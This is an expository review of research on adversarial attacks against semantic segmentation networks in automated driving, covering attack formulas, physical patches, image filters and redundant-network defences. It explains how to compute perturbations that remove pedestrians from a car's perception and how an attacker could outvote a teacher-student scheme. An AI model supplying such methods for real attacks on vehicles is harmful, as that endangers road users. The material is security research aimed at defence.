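# Tim Fingscheidt's research on adversarial attacks against semantic segmentation for automated driving

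## Semantic segmentation and the attacker the papers assume

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. An automated car can use it to identify what is where in a camera image. Neural networks do this well on ordinary images but can fail badly when someone adds an adversarial perturbation, a small change computed to cause errors and often too faint for a person to notice. Tim Fingscheidt, a professor at Technische Universität Braunschweig in Germany, has published on this problem since 2019 with his doctoral students and with engineers from Volkswagen and the car supplier Valeo.

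Andreas Bär, Fingscheidt and two Volkswagen researchers, Fabian Hüger and Peter Schlicht, began in June 2019 with a paper on pairs of teacher and student networks. In April 2020, Klingner, Bär and Fingscheidt tried adding depth estimation as a second training task in *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training*. Bär and the Volkswagen partners followed in June with a paper on redundant networks that vote. *From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense* (December 2020), written with funding from a German federal ministry, uses an image filter. *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues, 2021) is an overview with its own experiments, supported by Volkswagen. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception*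 (Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a collaboration with Valeo, covers recognising an attack while it happens.

### From pixels to a driving decision

A colour image of height $H$ and width $W$ is a grid of $H \cdot W$ pixels with three colour values each. For every pixel $i$ and every class $s$, the network computes a probability $P(s \mid i, x)$, where $x$ is the whole image. The pixel's label is the class with the highest probability, and the grid of labels is the segmentation mask. A tiny change in the probabilities can turn a pixel at 51% pedestrian and 49% road into road, and the mask does not show how close the two classes were. Because each probability depends on the whole image, a change in one corner can alter labels elsewhere.

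In *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) describe how perception feeds planning, planning feeds control, and each stage takes the previous one's output as correct. If the mask shows road where a person stands, the planner can lay a path through that person, unless another sensor contradicts the camera. Vehicles usually have other sensors, and the research vehicle that Bär and colleagues describe also carries radar and lidar (a laser scanner). They chose camera segmentation because cameras are cheaper than lidar and produce less data, which makes it attractive to carmakers.

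### Scoring a mask

The standard score is the mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For each class it divides the correctly labelled pixels by all pixels that belong to the class or that the network assigned to it, and then it averages over the $N$ classes:

$$\mathrm{mIoU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s} \frac{TP_s}{TP_s + FP_s + FN_s}$$

$TP_s$ counts the pixels of class $s$ that the network classified correctly, $FP_s$ the pixels it wrongly assigned to $s$, and $FN_s$ the pixels of $s$ that it missed.

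In an image of 100 pixels, 80 are road and 20 are pedestrian, and an attack makes the model label every pedestrian pixel as road. Road then has 80 correct pixels and 20 false ones, so its IoU is 80/100 = 0.8. The pedestrian IoU is 0/20 = 0. The mIoU, the mean of the two, is 0.4, while pixel accuracy is still 80% even though the model misses the pedestrian completely.

The score does not measure danger, though. Suppose the attack instead turns 20 road pixels into pedestrians. Road then scores 60/80 = 0.75, pedestrian 20/40 = 0.5, and the mIoU is 0.625. This ranks the false pedestrians as the milder error, but only because pedestrians are the smaller class. Losing one class also lowers the mIoU less when there are more classes. The Cityscapes benchmark, a public dataset of German street scenes, scores 19 classes, so an attack that erased every pedestrian and changed nothing else would lower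 an otherwise perfect network's mIoU by only a little over five percentage points. Klingner and colleagues also specify that the counts are summed over all test images before the division, so one pedestrian missing from one frame hardly changes the score.

Networks differ in how good they are to begin with, so the group usually compares them by a ratio:

$$Q = \frac{\mathrm{mIoU\ on\ perturbed\ images}}{\mathrm{mIoU\ on\ clean\ images}}$$

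A clean image is one without any added perturbation. $Q$ is 0.4 if the network in the first example scored 1.0 before the attack, and 0.5 if it scored 0.8. A network that is mediocre on clean images can therefore still have a high $Q$, so both numbers are worth checking.

### Computing the perturbation

The simplest attack in these papers is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. Klingner and colleagues write it as

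$$x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\bar{y}, y(x))\big)$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $x^{\mathrm{adv}}$ the perturbed image, $y(x)$ the network's output and $\bar{y}$ the correct labelling. $J$ is the loss, the error that training minimizes. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for each colour value of each pixel, how fast the error changes as that value rises. The sign function keeps only whether each rate is positive or negative, so every colour value moves by the same small step $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the error.

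Using the sign of the gradient is a sensible choice. For a small perturbation $r$, the error grows by roughly the sum of $r_j$ times the gradient at $j$, over all colour values $j$. If no $r_j$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in size, this sum is largest when every $r_j$ has size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as its gradient. A Cityscapes image has 1024 × 2048 pixels in three colours, or about 6.3 million values. Each change adds almost nothing to the error, but the effects add up, whereas those of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out.

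Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step in smaller moves. After each move, the attacker brings any value that has changed by more than the limit back within it, then recomputes the gradient at the new image. This helps because the gradient describes the network accurately only near the current image, so one large step can overshoot. Klingner and colleagues treat PGD as the stronger test for this reason.

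The perturbation strength $\epsilon$ has two meanings in the group's papers. Bär and colleagues use it as a cap: no colour value may change by more than $\epsilon$. For Klingner and colleagues, and again in the 2022 detection paper, it is a root-mean-square average, the usual measure of noise in signal processing:

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{HWC}\,\mathrm{E}\big(\lVert r \rVert_2^2\big)}$$

$C$ is the number of colour channels, three, and $\mathrm{E}$ the expected value. In words: square all the changes, average them, take the root. For FGSM the two meanings coincide. Every change is either $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, so every square is $\epsilon^2$, the average is $\epsilon^2$ and the root is $\epsilon$, which is also the largest change. (Values already at full black or white cannot move further, a small exception.)

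For other perturbations, the cap and the average differ. If an attack changes half the values by 8, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and leaves the rest unchanged, the cap is 8 but the average is about 5.7. Gaussian noise with an average of 8 has no cap, and it changes about a third of the values by more than 8. Klingner and colleagues wanted to compare attacks with noise, and the average is better for this because equal $\epsilon$ then means an equal signal-to-noise ratio. However, an $\epsilon$ from one paper can't be compared with an $\epsilon$ from another without checking how each paper defines it.

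### What the attacker knows and wants

In *The Attack Generator* (2019), Assion, Schlicht and colleagues sorted attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and means of access. Fingscheidt was not involved, but Schlicht and Hüger of Volkswagen were, and the scheme fits the Braunschweig papers well.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the network. A white-box attacker has its structure and all its weights. Weaker attackers see only the output probabilities, or only the final labels, or may try only a limited number of images, and a full black-box attacker cannot observe the network at all. FGSM and PGD need the gradient, so anyone who runs them directly on the target is a white-box attacker. Klingner and colleagues also test an attacker who knows their detector and tries to evade it. Bär and colleagues point out that an attacker can use the network's own output on the clean image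 in place of the correct labelling $\bar{y}$, which is unavailable in live traffic because nobody labels it by hand.

White-box tests make sense for judging a defence, because one that holds against an attacker who knows everything should also hold against one who knows less. They are less useful for judging how likely an attack is, which depends on whether a pattern computed on one network also works on another. In introducing the danger of attacks, Klingner and colleagues note that various perturbations do transfer. Newer evidence suggests that patches, which are patterns confined to a small area, do not. Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, computed one patch for each of seven segmentation networks and tried every patch on every network. One of the seven was ICNet, a fast network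 that reads the image at three resolutions and that Bär and colleagues also attacked. BiSeNetV2, the most fragile of the seven, had an mIoU of 0.684 with a patch of random pixels and 0.299 with the patch computed for it. None of the six patches computed for other networks lowered its mIoU at all. However, Shekhar and colleagues did not optimise their patches to transfer, and a faint pattern over the whole image may behave differently.

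The crudest goal is to cause as many wrong labels as possible, but the resulting mask can be so absurd that a simple plausibility check might catch it. A more careful attacker chooses a specific error. One option is a fixed false mask, such as an empty street, which Bär and colleagues consider usable only while the car stands still, because the mask doesn't change with the view. Another option, which also works in a moving car, is to remove one class, such as pedestrians, fill the gap with whatever surrounds them and leave the rest of the scene alone. Assion and colleagues add a third, shrinking pedestrians in the mask so that they appear further away than they are.

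Finally, attacks differ in how many images one pattern must fit. FGSM and PGD compute a new pattern for each image. With a camera running at 20 frames per second, the attacker would have 50 milliseconds to capture a frame, compute the pattern and insert it. A universal perturbation, one fixed pattern that misleads a network on many different images, removes this time limit because the attacker can prepare it in advance.

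### How the pattern would reach the network

All of this assumes that the attacker can change the image, and the papers give little detail on how. Vehicles may come to share sensor data, including camera data, with each other and with servers, and Bär and colleagues call this exchange a possible "loophole" for feeding manipulated images to every car in range. They describe this as one scenario among many and do not implement it. Klingner and colleagues mention that an attacker could also stick patches onto the camera itself. In most of the experiments, the group adds the pattern by computer to stored images from Cityscapes and KITTI, another public dataset of German street scenes.

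An attacker who can write into the image stream through the data-sharing route does not need a subtle pattern. They could, for example, replay the previous day's footage of an empty street. A faint perturbation has an advantage only if a person or a program checks the images for tampering, or if the attacker can add to the signal but not replace it.

An attacker without access to the data has to put something in front of the camera. Since the attacker can't lay a faint pattern over an entire street, the physical attack uses a visible patch that covers a limited area but may change the pixels there by any amount. The patch must still work after printing, in changing light, and at varying distances and angles as the camera approaches. The usual method, expectation over transformation (EOT), optimises the patch for its average effect over many random shifts, scalings and changes of brightness.

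In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2022), Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues tested such patches first on the computer and then on the street. They cite the 2021 article by Bär and colleagues as an example of work that still evaluates safety-critical systems with digital attacks, which in their view transfer poorly to the real world. ICNet's mIoU on Cityscapes images was 0.78 without a patch, 0.67 with a random patch of 200 × 400 pixels, 0.50 with an EOT patch and 0.45 with a patch computed without EOT. They then put the patches on billboards of 3.75 by 7.5 metres in the driving simulator CARLA. There, the patch computed without EOT, which had been the strongest on the Cityscapes images, lowered ICNet's mIoU no more than a random patch did. Compared with a random patch, even one computed for the exact position of the billboard lowered ICNet's mIoU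 by only 0.03 to 0.04 at all three locations, though it lowered BiSeNet's by 0.13 at one of them.

Nesti and colleagues also printed a poster of 1 by 2 metres and filmed it outdoors to test ICNet. The poster changed the labels over a sizeable area around it but not in distant parts of the picture, and its effect weakened with distance from the camera. They conclude that the practical relevance of such attacks on segmentation is questionable. The digital and simulated results support this conclusion well, but the outdoor test is weaker evidence. A determined attacker could do better, because the test used only one poster, with about a fourteenth of the area of the simulated billboards, and did not use the position-specific method, which they could not yet carry out in the street.

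In *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, a follow-up, Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues again found that the patch often affected only its surroundings. This may depend on the type of network. Shekhar and colleagues saw the same in convolutional networks, which build up their output from small neighbourhoods of the image. By contrast, in Segformer, a transformer, which relates all parts of the image to each other, a patch in the centre spread false "building" labels far into the sky and trees. The test was digital, but it suggests that the reassuring Nesti result does not extend to every newer architecture.

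A local effect can also be enough if the patch is in the right place. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a patch on a sheet of A4 paper, fixed to a pedestrian's chest and filmed from an approaching car. The network found the person with a confidence above 0.9 when the sheet was blank, but failed completely when it carried the patch. This network was an object detector, which draws a box around each person and does not label pixels, and hiding one box is probably easier than changing the labels of thousands of pixels. Still, Nesti and colleagues put their patches on billboards, Shekhar and colleagues put theirs in the middle of the image, and neither team tried one on a person.

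Complete systems have proved harder to mislead than single networks, though not always. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports tests of published sign attacks on commercial traffic-sign recognition systems. The attacks succeeded much less often than expected overall, but worked every time against certain functions. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites similarly mixed results. One team hid objects from the detector in more than 70% of cases without affecting the full driving system, while another used a patch on the road surface to make a lane-keeping system leave its lane before a driver could have reacted.

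There is little evidence at this level for camera segmentation. Khan and colleagues find that most of the studies they review tested attacks on datasets or in simulators, and only some tested them physically. They list five studies under semantic segmentation. Four attack lidar alone, and the fifth attacks lidar and camera together.

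## Attacks on a street-scene network and filters that clean the image

Bär and colleagues chose ICNet for the experiments in their 2021 article partly because it seemed hard to attack. Arnab, Miksik and Torr had earlier compared segmentation networks and found that those processing the image at several scales, as ICNet does, were often the most robust to simple attacks. ICNet is also fast. The public version that Bär and colleagues used processes 19 to 26 full-size Cityscapes images per second, depending on the graphics card, and its mIoU on the clean validation images is 67.26%. They attacked it in three ways, each with full knowledge of its weights, and then tried to counter the attacks by filtering the image before it reached the network.

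### Pushing each pixel towards its least likely class

FGSM moves the image away from the correct labelling. The least-likely class method, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced, moves it towards a particular wrong one. For each pixel, the target is the class to which the network gives the lowest probability on the clean image:

$$x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x - \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(y(x), s^{o}(x))\big)$$

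Here $s^{o}(x)$ is the mask of least likely classes and $\lambda$ is the step size. The $\lambda$ term is now subtracted because the attacker wants a small error relative to the false mask.

The attacker can take one step of size $\epsilon$, or many steps of size 1 with the total change capped at $\epsilon$. For the many-step attack, Bär and colleagues set the number of steps to the smaller of $\epsilon + 4$ and $1.25\epsilon$, rounded down, which gives ten steps for $\epsilon = 8$. At $\epsilon = 8$, the change to the image is mostly invisible, but it dramatically altered the segmentation mask of their example image.

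On Cityscapes, one large step did more damage than many small ones, although many small steps should do more, for the same reason that PGD is stronger than FGSM. Arnab and colleagues had seen the same result on Cityscapes but not on Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs, and suspected that something specific to Cityscapes caused it. The cap may also contribute. A single step changes every colour value by the full $\epsilon$, whereas over many steps a value whose gradient keeps changing sign moves back and forth and can end up well inside the cap, so the average change is smaller for the same $\epsilon$. This should hold for Pascal VOC too, though, so it can't be the whole explanation. Bär and colleagues left the question open and turned to attacks with more realistic masks.

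### Removing pedestrians from the mask

The dynamic nearest neighbour method comes from work by Metzen and colleagues in 2017. The attacker first runs the network on the clean image to get its mask $m(x)$ and picks a class $o$ to remove, such as pedestrians. The false mask is then

$$m_i^{\mathrm{false}} = \begin{cases} m_i(x) & \text{if } m_i(x) \neq o \\ m_j(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

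where $j$ is the pixel closest to $i$ that has some other class. If a pedestrian stands on a pavement in front of a building, the legs become pavement and the head becomes building. Finally, the attacker takes small gradient steps towards this false mask, just as in the least-likely class method. Bär and colleagues used $\epsilon = 10$, which by their rule means 12 steps.

They show one image from which they removed the pedestrians and one from which they removed the cars. In both, the other classes remained and the filled-in regions looked plausible. Over the whole validation set, the attack lowered ICNet's mIoU from 67.3% to 57.6%, a $Q$ of 0.86.

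That score makes the network look only slightly worse because pedestrians are just one of the 19 scored classes. If the network's IoU for pedestrians was 60% before the attack, losing every one of them would lower the mean by 60/19, or about 3.2 points. The measured drop of 9.7 points is too large for the loss of one class alone, which can lower the mean by at most 5.3. Some of the drop may come from the road and building classes, which gain false pixels where people or cars stood, or the figure may combine the removal of several classes. Bär and colleagues give a single average without saying which class they removed for it. They also do not report the share of pedestrian pixels that the network still labels correctly, which would be more useful.

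This attack would be hard to run live because camera frames arrive only 50 milliseconds apart, and each of the 12 steps requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. At 26 images per second, a forward pass takes 38 milliseconds. The 12 forward passes for one pattern would take nearly half a second on that hardware, and the backward passes would add more time. Faster hardware would reduce the delay, and a universal pattern would remove it because it could be computed in advance and reused across images. The 2017 paper by Metzen and colleagues was about universal perturbations, but Bär and colleagues computed a separate pattern for each image.

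### A universal pattern made without driving images

Fast Feature Fool, from Mopuri and colleagues, produces one fixed pattern for all images, and the attacker needs no images to compute it. The attacker feeds the pattern $r$ alone into the network and adjusts it to minimize

$$J(r) = -\log \prod_{\ell} \lVert f_\ell(r) \rVert_2$$

subject to the cap $\epsilon$, again 10. $f_\ell(r)$ stands for the activations of layer $\ell$, the numbers which that layer passes on to the next. A lower $J$ means stronger activations throughout the network. Because of the logarithm, doubling the activations of a weak layer counts as much as doubling those of a strong one, so the pattern has to excite all the layers. When the attacker adds it to a street scene, the activations it causes can drown out those that come from the street.

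ICNet's mIoU fell to 4.6%, the score a network would get with an IoU of 87% on one class and zero on the other 18. In all four example images, the pedestrians and cars disappeared from the mask, but so did most of the scene's structure. A plausibility check would be much more likely to detect this than the neat removal of a pedestrian.

Although the attacker needs no images, computing the pattern does require ICNet's weights. Hashemi, Bär and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models*, looked for universal patterns that also mislead networks whose weights the attacker doesn't have. They worked with classifiers, which assign one label to a whole photograph, and compared the average activations of different classifiers layer by layer. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the classifiers ResNet-18 and VGG-16 scored 0.58 in the first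 layer, 0.29 in the second and 0.00 in the sixth. A pattern that disturbs the first layer of one network should therefore have a fair chance of disturbing the first layer of another. Hashemi and colleagues trained a generator, a network that turns random noise into a pattern, with the loss

$$J = -\alpha \, J^{\mathrm{CE}} + (1-\alpha)\, J_1^{\mathrm{FFF}}$$

$J^{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the classifier's error on the perturbed image, and $J_1^{\mathrm{FFF}}$ is the Fast Feature Fool loss for the first layer only. The team set the weight $\alpha$ to 0.7. With a cap of 10, the patterns fooled their target classifiers on 93.36% of images on average, compared with 82.16% for the best earlier method in their comparison.

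The same team extended this work in a chapter of *Deep Neural Networks and Data for Automated Driving* (2022), edited by Fingscheidt, Gottschalk and Houben. A pattern computed on the deep classifier ResNet-152 fooled VGG-16 on 86% of images, but one computed on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-152 on only 36%. When the team replaced the first layer in the loss with deeper ones, the success rate on an unknown network dropped by more than 20%, which supports their reasoning about the first layer. On street scenes, a pattern computed on the segmentation network ERFNet lowered the mIoU of another, FCN-8, by more than a rival generator's pattern did at all four strengths tested. So a faint pattern over the whole image can transfer between at least these two segmentation networks, whereas the patches that Shekhar and colleagues tested did not transfer. The team proposes adding such patterns to the robustness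 tests for perception software.

### Image quilting and non-local means

Retraining a network to resist attacks protects only that network, and Bär and colleagues point out that it is not always possible when someone else trained the network. They therefore concentrated on filters that change the image instead of the network.

Image quilting, which Guo and colleagues proposed as a defence in 2018, rebuilds the image from clean pieces. Bär and colleagues collected a million patches of 5 × 5 pixels from the Cityscapes training images. The filter replaces every patch of an incoming image, perturbed or not, with the most similar one in this collection. The closest match to a perturbed patch may still resemble the perturbation. The search is also large, because a Cityscapes image contains about 84,000 patches of this size even without overlap, and each needs its nearest match among a million.

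Non-local means is a noise filter from 2005. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it:

$$\hat{x}_i = \sum_j w_{i,j}\, x_j, \qquad w_{i,j} = \frac{1}{Z_i} \exp\left(-\frac{d_{i,j}^2}{h^2}\right)$$

$d_{i,j}$ measures how much the patches around pixels $i$ and $j$ differ, and $Z_i$ scales the weights so they add up to one. Before this scaling, a pixel with an identical surrounding patch has a weight of 1, one whose patch differs by $h$ has 0.37, and one whose patch differs by $2h$ has 0.02. The filter averages road with road and leaves the edge of a car fairly sharp, because pixels on opposite sides of the edge have different surroundings. Bär and colleagues compared patches of 7 × 7 pixels within a window of 9 × 9 and set $h$ to 2.15 times the estimated noise in the image, so noisier images get more smoothing.

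They report these average mIoU values on the Cityscapes validation set:

| ICNet's input | Nearest neighbour attack | Fast Feature Fool |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 67.3% | 67.3% |
| Attacked, no filter | 57.6% | 4.6% |
| Attacked, non-local means | 60.2% | 25.7% |
| Attacked, image quilting | 61.2% | 18.8% |
| Attacked, both filters | 63.3% | 46.0% |

Quilting worked better against the nearest neighbour attack, while non-local means worked better against Fast Feature Fool. Combining the two filters worked best against both attacks. Against Fast Feature Fool, the combination gained 41.4 points, more than the 35.3-point sum of the filters' separate gains, but the network still scored almost a third lower than it did on clean images.

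The result for the nearest neighbour attack is harder to interpret. The filters recovered 5.7 of the 9.7 lost points, but the average doesn't show whether those points came from pedestrians. Bär and colleagues also give no score for clean images after filtering. If the two filters lower that score by a few points, which is plausible for a method that rebuilds the whole picture from patches, then 63.3% may be close to the best possible value, with almost none of the attack's effect left. If they don't lower it, four points of damage remain. The team did not tune the filters extensively, so better settings may exist. They also give no running times, and a car would need the result within a frame or so.

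### Filtering out the attack's own frequencies

Quilting and non-local means use no information about what a perturbation looks like. In *From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense*, Nikhil Kapoor, Bär, Fingscheidt and their Volkswagen colleagues examined the perturbations and found a recognisable pattern in them.

They used the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from slow changes in brightness across the whole scene to fine stripes that alternate from pixel to pixel. The spectrum gives the strength of each wave. When they averaged the spectra of perturbations computed on ICNet over all 2,975 Cityscapes training images, they found a regular grid that was absent from clean images. The grid remained when they varied $\epsilon$ from 5 to 20 and the number of steps from 10 to 50. It also appeared with four types of attack with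 very different goals, including Mopuri's universal pattern and an attack that removes a chosen class. The spectra of perturbations computed on FCN, an older segmentation network, had a box-shaped pattern instead.

The cause seems to be how networks resize images. ICNet uses interpolation at six places to shrink or enlarge its data. When Kapoor and colleagues changed only the interpolation method, the grid also changed, becoming fainter with more advanced methods. This may be because resizing can leave some pixels with no influence on the output. For example, if a layer shrinks the image by keeping every second pixel, the discarded pixels don't affect later layers, so the gradient through that layer is zero there. An attack that follows the gradient then leaves marks two pixels apart, and this regular spacing produces regular peaks in the image's spectrum. Smoother interpolation spreads the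 gradient over neighbouring pixels and weakens the peaks.

A Wiener filter, a standard tool for removing noise from sound and images, can exploit such a signature. It multiplies each wave in the spectrum by a factor between 0 and 1:

$$G = \frac{\mathrm{SNR}}{1 + \mathrm{SNR}}$$

SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the power of the clean image at that frequency divided by the power of the perturbation. If the image is nine times as powerful as the perturbation, $G = 9/10$, and the filter keeps 90% of the wave. If the perturbation is four times as powerful as the image, the SNR is 0.25 and $G = 0.25/1.25 = 0.2$, so the filter removes 80%. It also removes 80% of the real image content at that frequency, so the method works best when the perturbation is concentrated at frequencies where street scenes have little content.

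In traffic, nobody knows the clean image and the perturbation separately. Kapoor and colleagues therefore computed $G$ for every training image and averaged the results into one fixed filter for each network. This works only because the pattern is similar from image to image. Each new network needs its own filter, but applying it takes only a Fourier transform, a multiplication and an inverse transform.

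They tested the Wiener filter against six attacks, counting attacks on cars and on pedestrians separately. A version averaged over all six raised the mIoU on attacked images by about 6 points for ICNet and 3 for FCN, and lowered it by 0.5 points on clean images. Non-local means did about as well on ICNet, with a gain of 5.8 points, but gained only 0.6 on FCN. JPEG compression, median blurring and the other simple filters in the comparison helped little on either network. As in the magazine article, a combination did best, this time the Wiener filter followed by non-local means.

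Surprisingly, a filter built only on a momentum version of FGSM gained more than the combined one, 8 points on ICNet and 3.4 on FCN, even though it was tested on five attacks that were not used to design it. One of the five was apparently the same method aimed at the other class, which made the test a little easier. This is still good evidence that the signature depends more on the network than on the attack. The combined filter restored the pixels better, reducing the mean squared error by 20 points compared with 13, but ICNet labelled the images from the momentum filter more accurately.

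It is hard to judge safety from these averages, which cover several kinds of attack and do not show which kind the filter stops. Six points would be more than half of what ICNet lost to the nearest neighbour attack in the magazine article, but less than a tenth of what it lost to Fast Feature Fool. A higher mIoU also does not necessarily mean a safer network. With no attack, FCN scored 48.5%, nine points lower than ICNet did under an attack that erases pedestrians or cars.

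### An attacker who allows for the filter

So far, the attacker has computed each perturbation as if there were no filter. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that attackers can often get past such defences by including them in the attack and using a smooth approximation for any step whose gradient can't be computed. Bär and colleagues cite this work as a reason filters still need improvement, but they did not test this kind of attack on quilting or non-local means.

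In one such test, Kapoor and colleagues attacked ICNet with the momentum version of FGSM, using 20 steps and a perturbation cap of 10, and applied the approximation method to every filter they compared. The combined Wiener filter kept a higher mIoU than any other single filter, and adding non-local means again helped.

The test shows that this attack, at this strength, does not erase the Wiener filter's lead over the alternatives. It can't establish that the filter is safe, because another attack could still succeed. There is reason to expect stronger attacks, since multiplying a spectrum by fixed factors is a linear operation, and an attacker who knows the factors can compute the exact gradient through the filter. The attacker would then shift the perturbation towards frequencies that the filter lets through, and the filter has to let many through to preserve the street scene. It is not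 yet known how much damage is possible at those frequencies alone. Tests with more steps, random restarts and other attack types would help to answer this.

### The advice to carmakers

Bär and colleagues conclude that, if filters without certification are the only protection, it is "to some extent true" that today's networks are unsuitable for safety-critical use in automated driving. Certification here means a mathematical guarantee about how the network behaves under small changes to its input, such as a proof that no perturbation below a given size can change a label. They urge car companies in particular to work on certification, warning that potentially fatal attacks would otherwise become possible and damage public acceptance.

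Their own results justify the caution, since a universal pattern made without regard to the filters still lowered ICNet's score by 21 points when both were running. A certificate would also give a guarantee that no series of attacks can, because it covers every perturbation up to its limit, including those that nobody has invented yet. However, a proof for a cap of 10 would not cover larger changes, such as a printed patch or replayed footage. Bär and colleagues do not certify ICNet or estimate what that would take for a network that labels two million pixels at once. Alongside certification, they recommend combining sensors, fallback strategies for when perception fails, and redundancy, for example through a second network that checks the first.

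## Redundant networks and training on a second task

A second network is a useful check on the first only if the two fail on different images. An identical copy doesn't help, because a perturbation that misleads one misleads both. Separately trained networks are better, but Hashemi and colleagues showed that a pattern computed on one can still mislead another. *On the Robustness of Redundant Teacher-Student Frameworks for Semantic Segmentation* (Bär, Hüger and colleagues, 2019) therefore adds a network whose weights keep changing while the car drives.

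### A student that keeps adapting

Engineers normally use teacher-student training to make networks smaller, by training a small student to reproduce the output of a large teacher. On their project page, *Adversarial Robustness of Teacher-Student Networks*, the researchers say they wanted to find out whether the same arrangement could make a set of networks harder to attack. They use a fixed teacher, a fixed student and a second student that keeps training while the car is on the road. An attacker who gets hold of the car's software can compute a perturbation using the two fixed networks. By the time the perturbation reaches the camera image, the second student's weights have changed, so the perturbation should work poorly against it.

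Further training alone would not guarantee this, since a network can change its weights and still respond to images in much the same way. The team therefore introduced an inverse feature matching loss. Ordinary feature matching trains a student to produce the same activations as its teacher, layer by layer. The inverse version rewards different activations, so that the student computes the same labels in a different way. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) likewise describes the adapting student as a network that explicitly attempts to become different from another one in the group.

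The two aims conflict. Some features, such as edges and the texture of asphalt, help any network find a road, and a student that avoids them will probably label the road less well. Bär and colleagues describe the quality they kept as "reasonably high".

On Cityscapes, they raised $Q$, the share of the clean mIoU that remains under attack, from about 35% to about 80% for perturbations computed on the static student. For a network with a clean mIoU of 70%, that would raise the mIoU under attack from 24.5% to 56%. This gain is much larger than the Wiener filter's on ICNet, although the attacks and networks differ too much for a direct comparison.

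The student needs labels to adapt while driving, but nobody labels images on the road. It could learn from the masks predicted by the fixed teacher network. An attack that misleads the teacher would then also give the student wrong labels, and the student could learn the same errors if the attack lasted long enough.

Drift is a risk even without an attacker. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tests CoTTA, a different method for adapting a segmentation network at run time, on a long simulated drive that repeatedly went from day to night. CoTTA's mIoU declined over time at the default learning rate and at every other rate except the lowest. A modified version maintained its mIoU much better, so the problem looks solvable, but a student that adapts for months would need to be tested for that long.

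### A majority vote

The car must act on a single mask, so Bär, Klingner and colleagues (2020) combined the three networks' outputs by majority vote in *Robust Semantic Segmentation by Redundant Networks with a Layer-Specific Loss Contribution*. If the teacher labels a pixel as road and both students label it as pedestrian, the result is pedestrian. The researchers also made the inverse feature matching loss depend on the layer, which improved the adapting student's mIoU by more than 20 points over earlier work.

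Suppose three networks vote on each pixel's label, each mislabels 10% of pixels, and an attack makes one of them wrong everywhere. The vote can fail only where at least one of the other two is also wrong. This is at most $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$ of pixels if their errors are independent, and at most 10% if they err on exactly the same pixels. The vote is therefore nearly as good as a single unattacked network. If the attack instead pushes two networks to the same wrong label everywhere, the vote is wrong everywhere, however good the third network is.

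The results fit the first case. Bär and colleagues report that their scheme virtually always performs as well as the best network that was not attacked. Under the strongest attacks, the mIoU was about 50% instead of 1 to 2%, and on clean images it stayed at about 75.7%, close to the original level, which gives a $Q$ of roughly 0.66. The remaining loss probably comes from transfer. Networks that were not targeted still receive the perturbed image, and if the best of them scores only about 50%, the perturbation must considerably damage its performance too.

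Three networks also cost more than one, and the adapting student needs backward passes as well as forward ones.

### An attacker who targets more than one network

The whole design rests on an assumption that Bär and colleagues state openly in their 2021 overview, namely that an attacker "has a hard time" dealing with a constantly adapting student. With a simple majority vote, however, the attacker may not have to deal with it at all. The teacher and the static student never change. An attacker who knows both can look for one perturbation $r$ that lowers the sum of their errors relative to a false mask,

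$$\min_r \; J_{\mathrm{teacher}}(x+r) + J_{\mathrm{student}}(x+r) \quad \text{with every } |r_j| \leq \epsilon$$

and follow the gradient of this sum just as PGD follows the gradient of one error. Wherever both networks give the same false label, they outvote the adapting student. Its dissent could still trigger a warning, but it would not correct the mask.

To mislead all three, the attacker has to include the adapting student in the sum. The most direct way would be to read its weights from the running car. An attacker who knows the starting weights, the training rule and the camera images could instead run the same updates on a copy, provided the training contains no secret random element. If some of the images are missing, the attacker could train several plausible versions of the student and compute one pattern that works on all of them. Whether this succeeds would depend on how much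 real adapted students differ from one another.

The 2019 result does not cover these attackers, because Bär and colleagues limit their claim to attacks "created from static model knowledge". For the 2020 scheme, the comparison with the best non-attacked network only makes sense when the attacker leaves at least one network alone, and the abstract gives no score for an attacker with access to the adapting student. Halmosi and colleagues conclude that such schemes are useful in practice but are "not hard defenses", since an attacker can construct inputs that mislead several models at once, which they say Bär and colleagues also note. The 50% figure is therefore good evidence of protection against an attacker who computes a perturbation on one network and hopes it carries over, but weak evidence of protection against one who knows how the vote works.

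### Learning depth alongside segmentation

Klingner, Bär and Fingscheidt tried to make a single network more robust without adding any work at run time. They trained it both to label each pixel and to estimate the pixel's distance from the camera. The network has one encoder, a ResNet-18 that turns the image into features, and two decoders, which turn those features into a segmentation mask and a depth map. After training, they removed the depth decoder, which left a network with the same structure and speed as one trained on segmentation alone.

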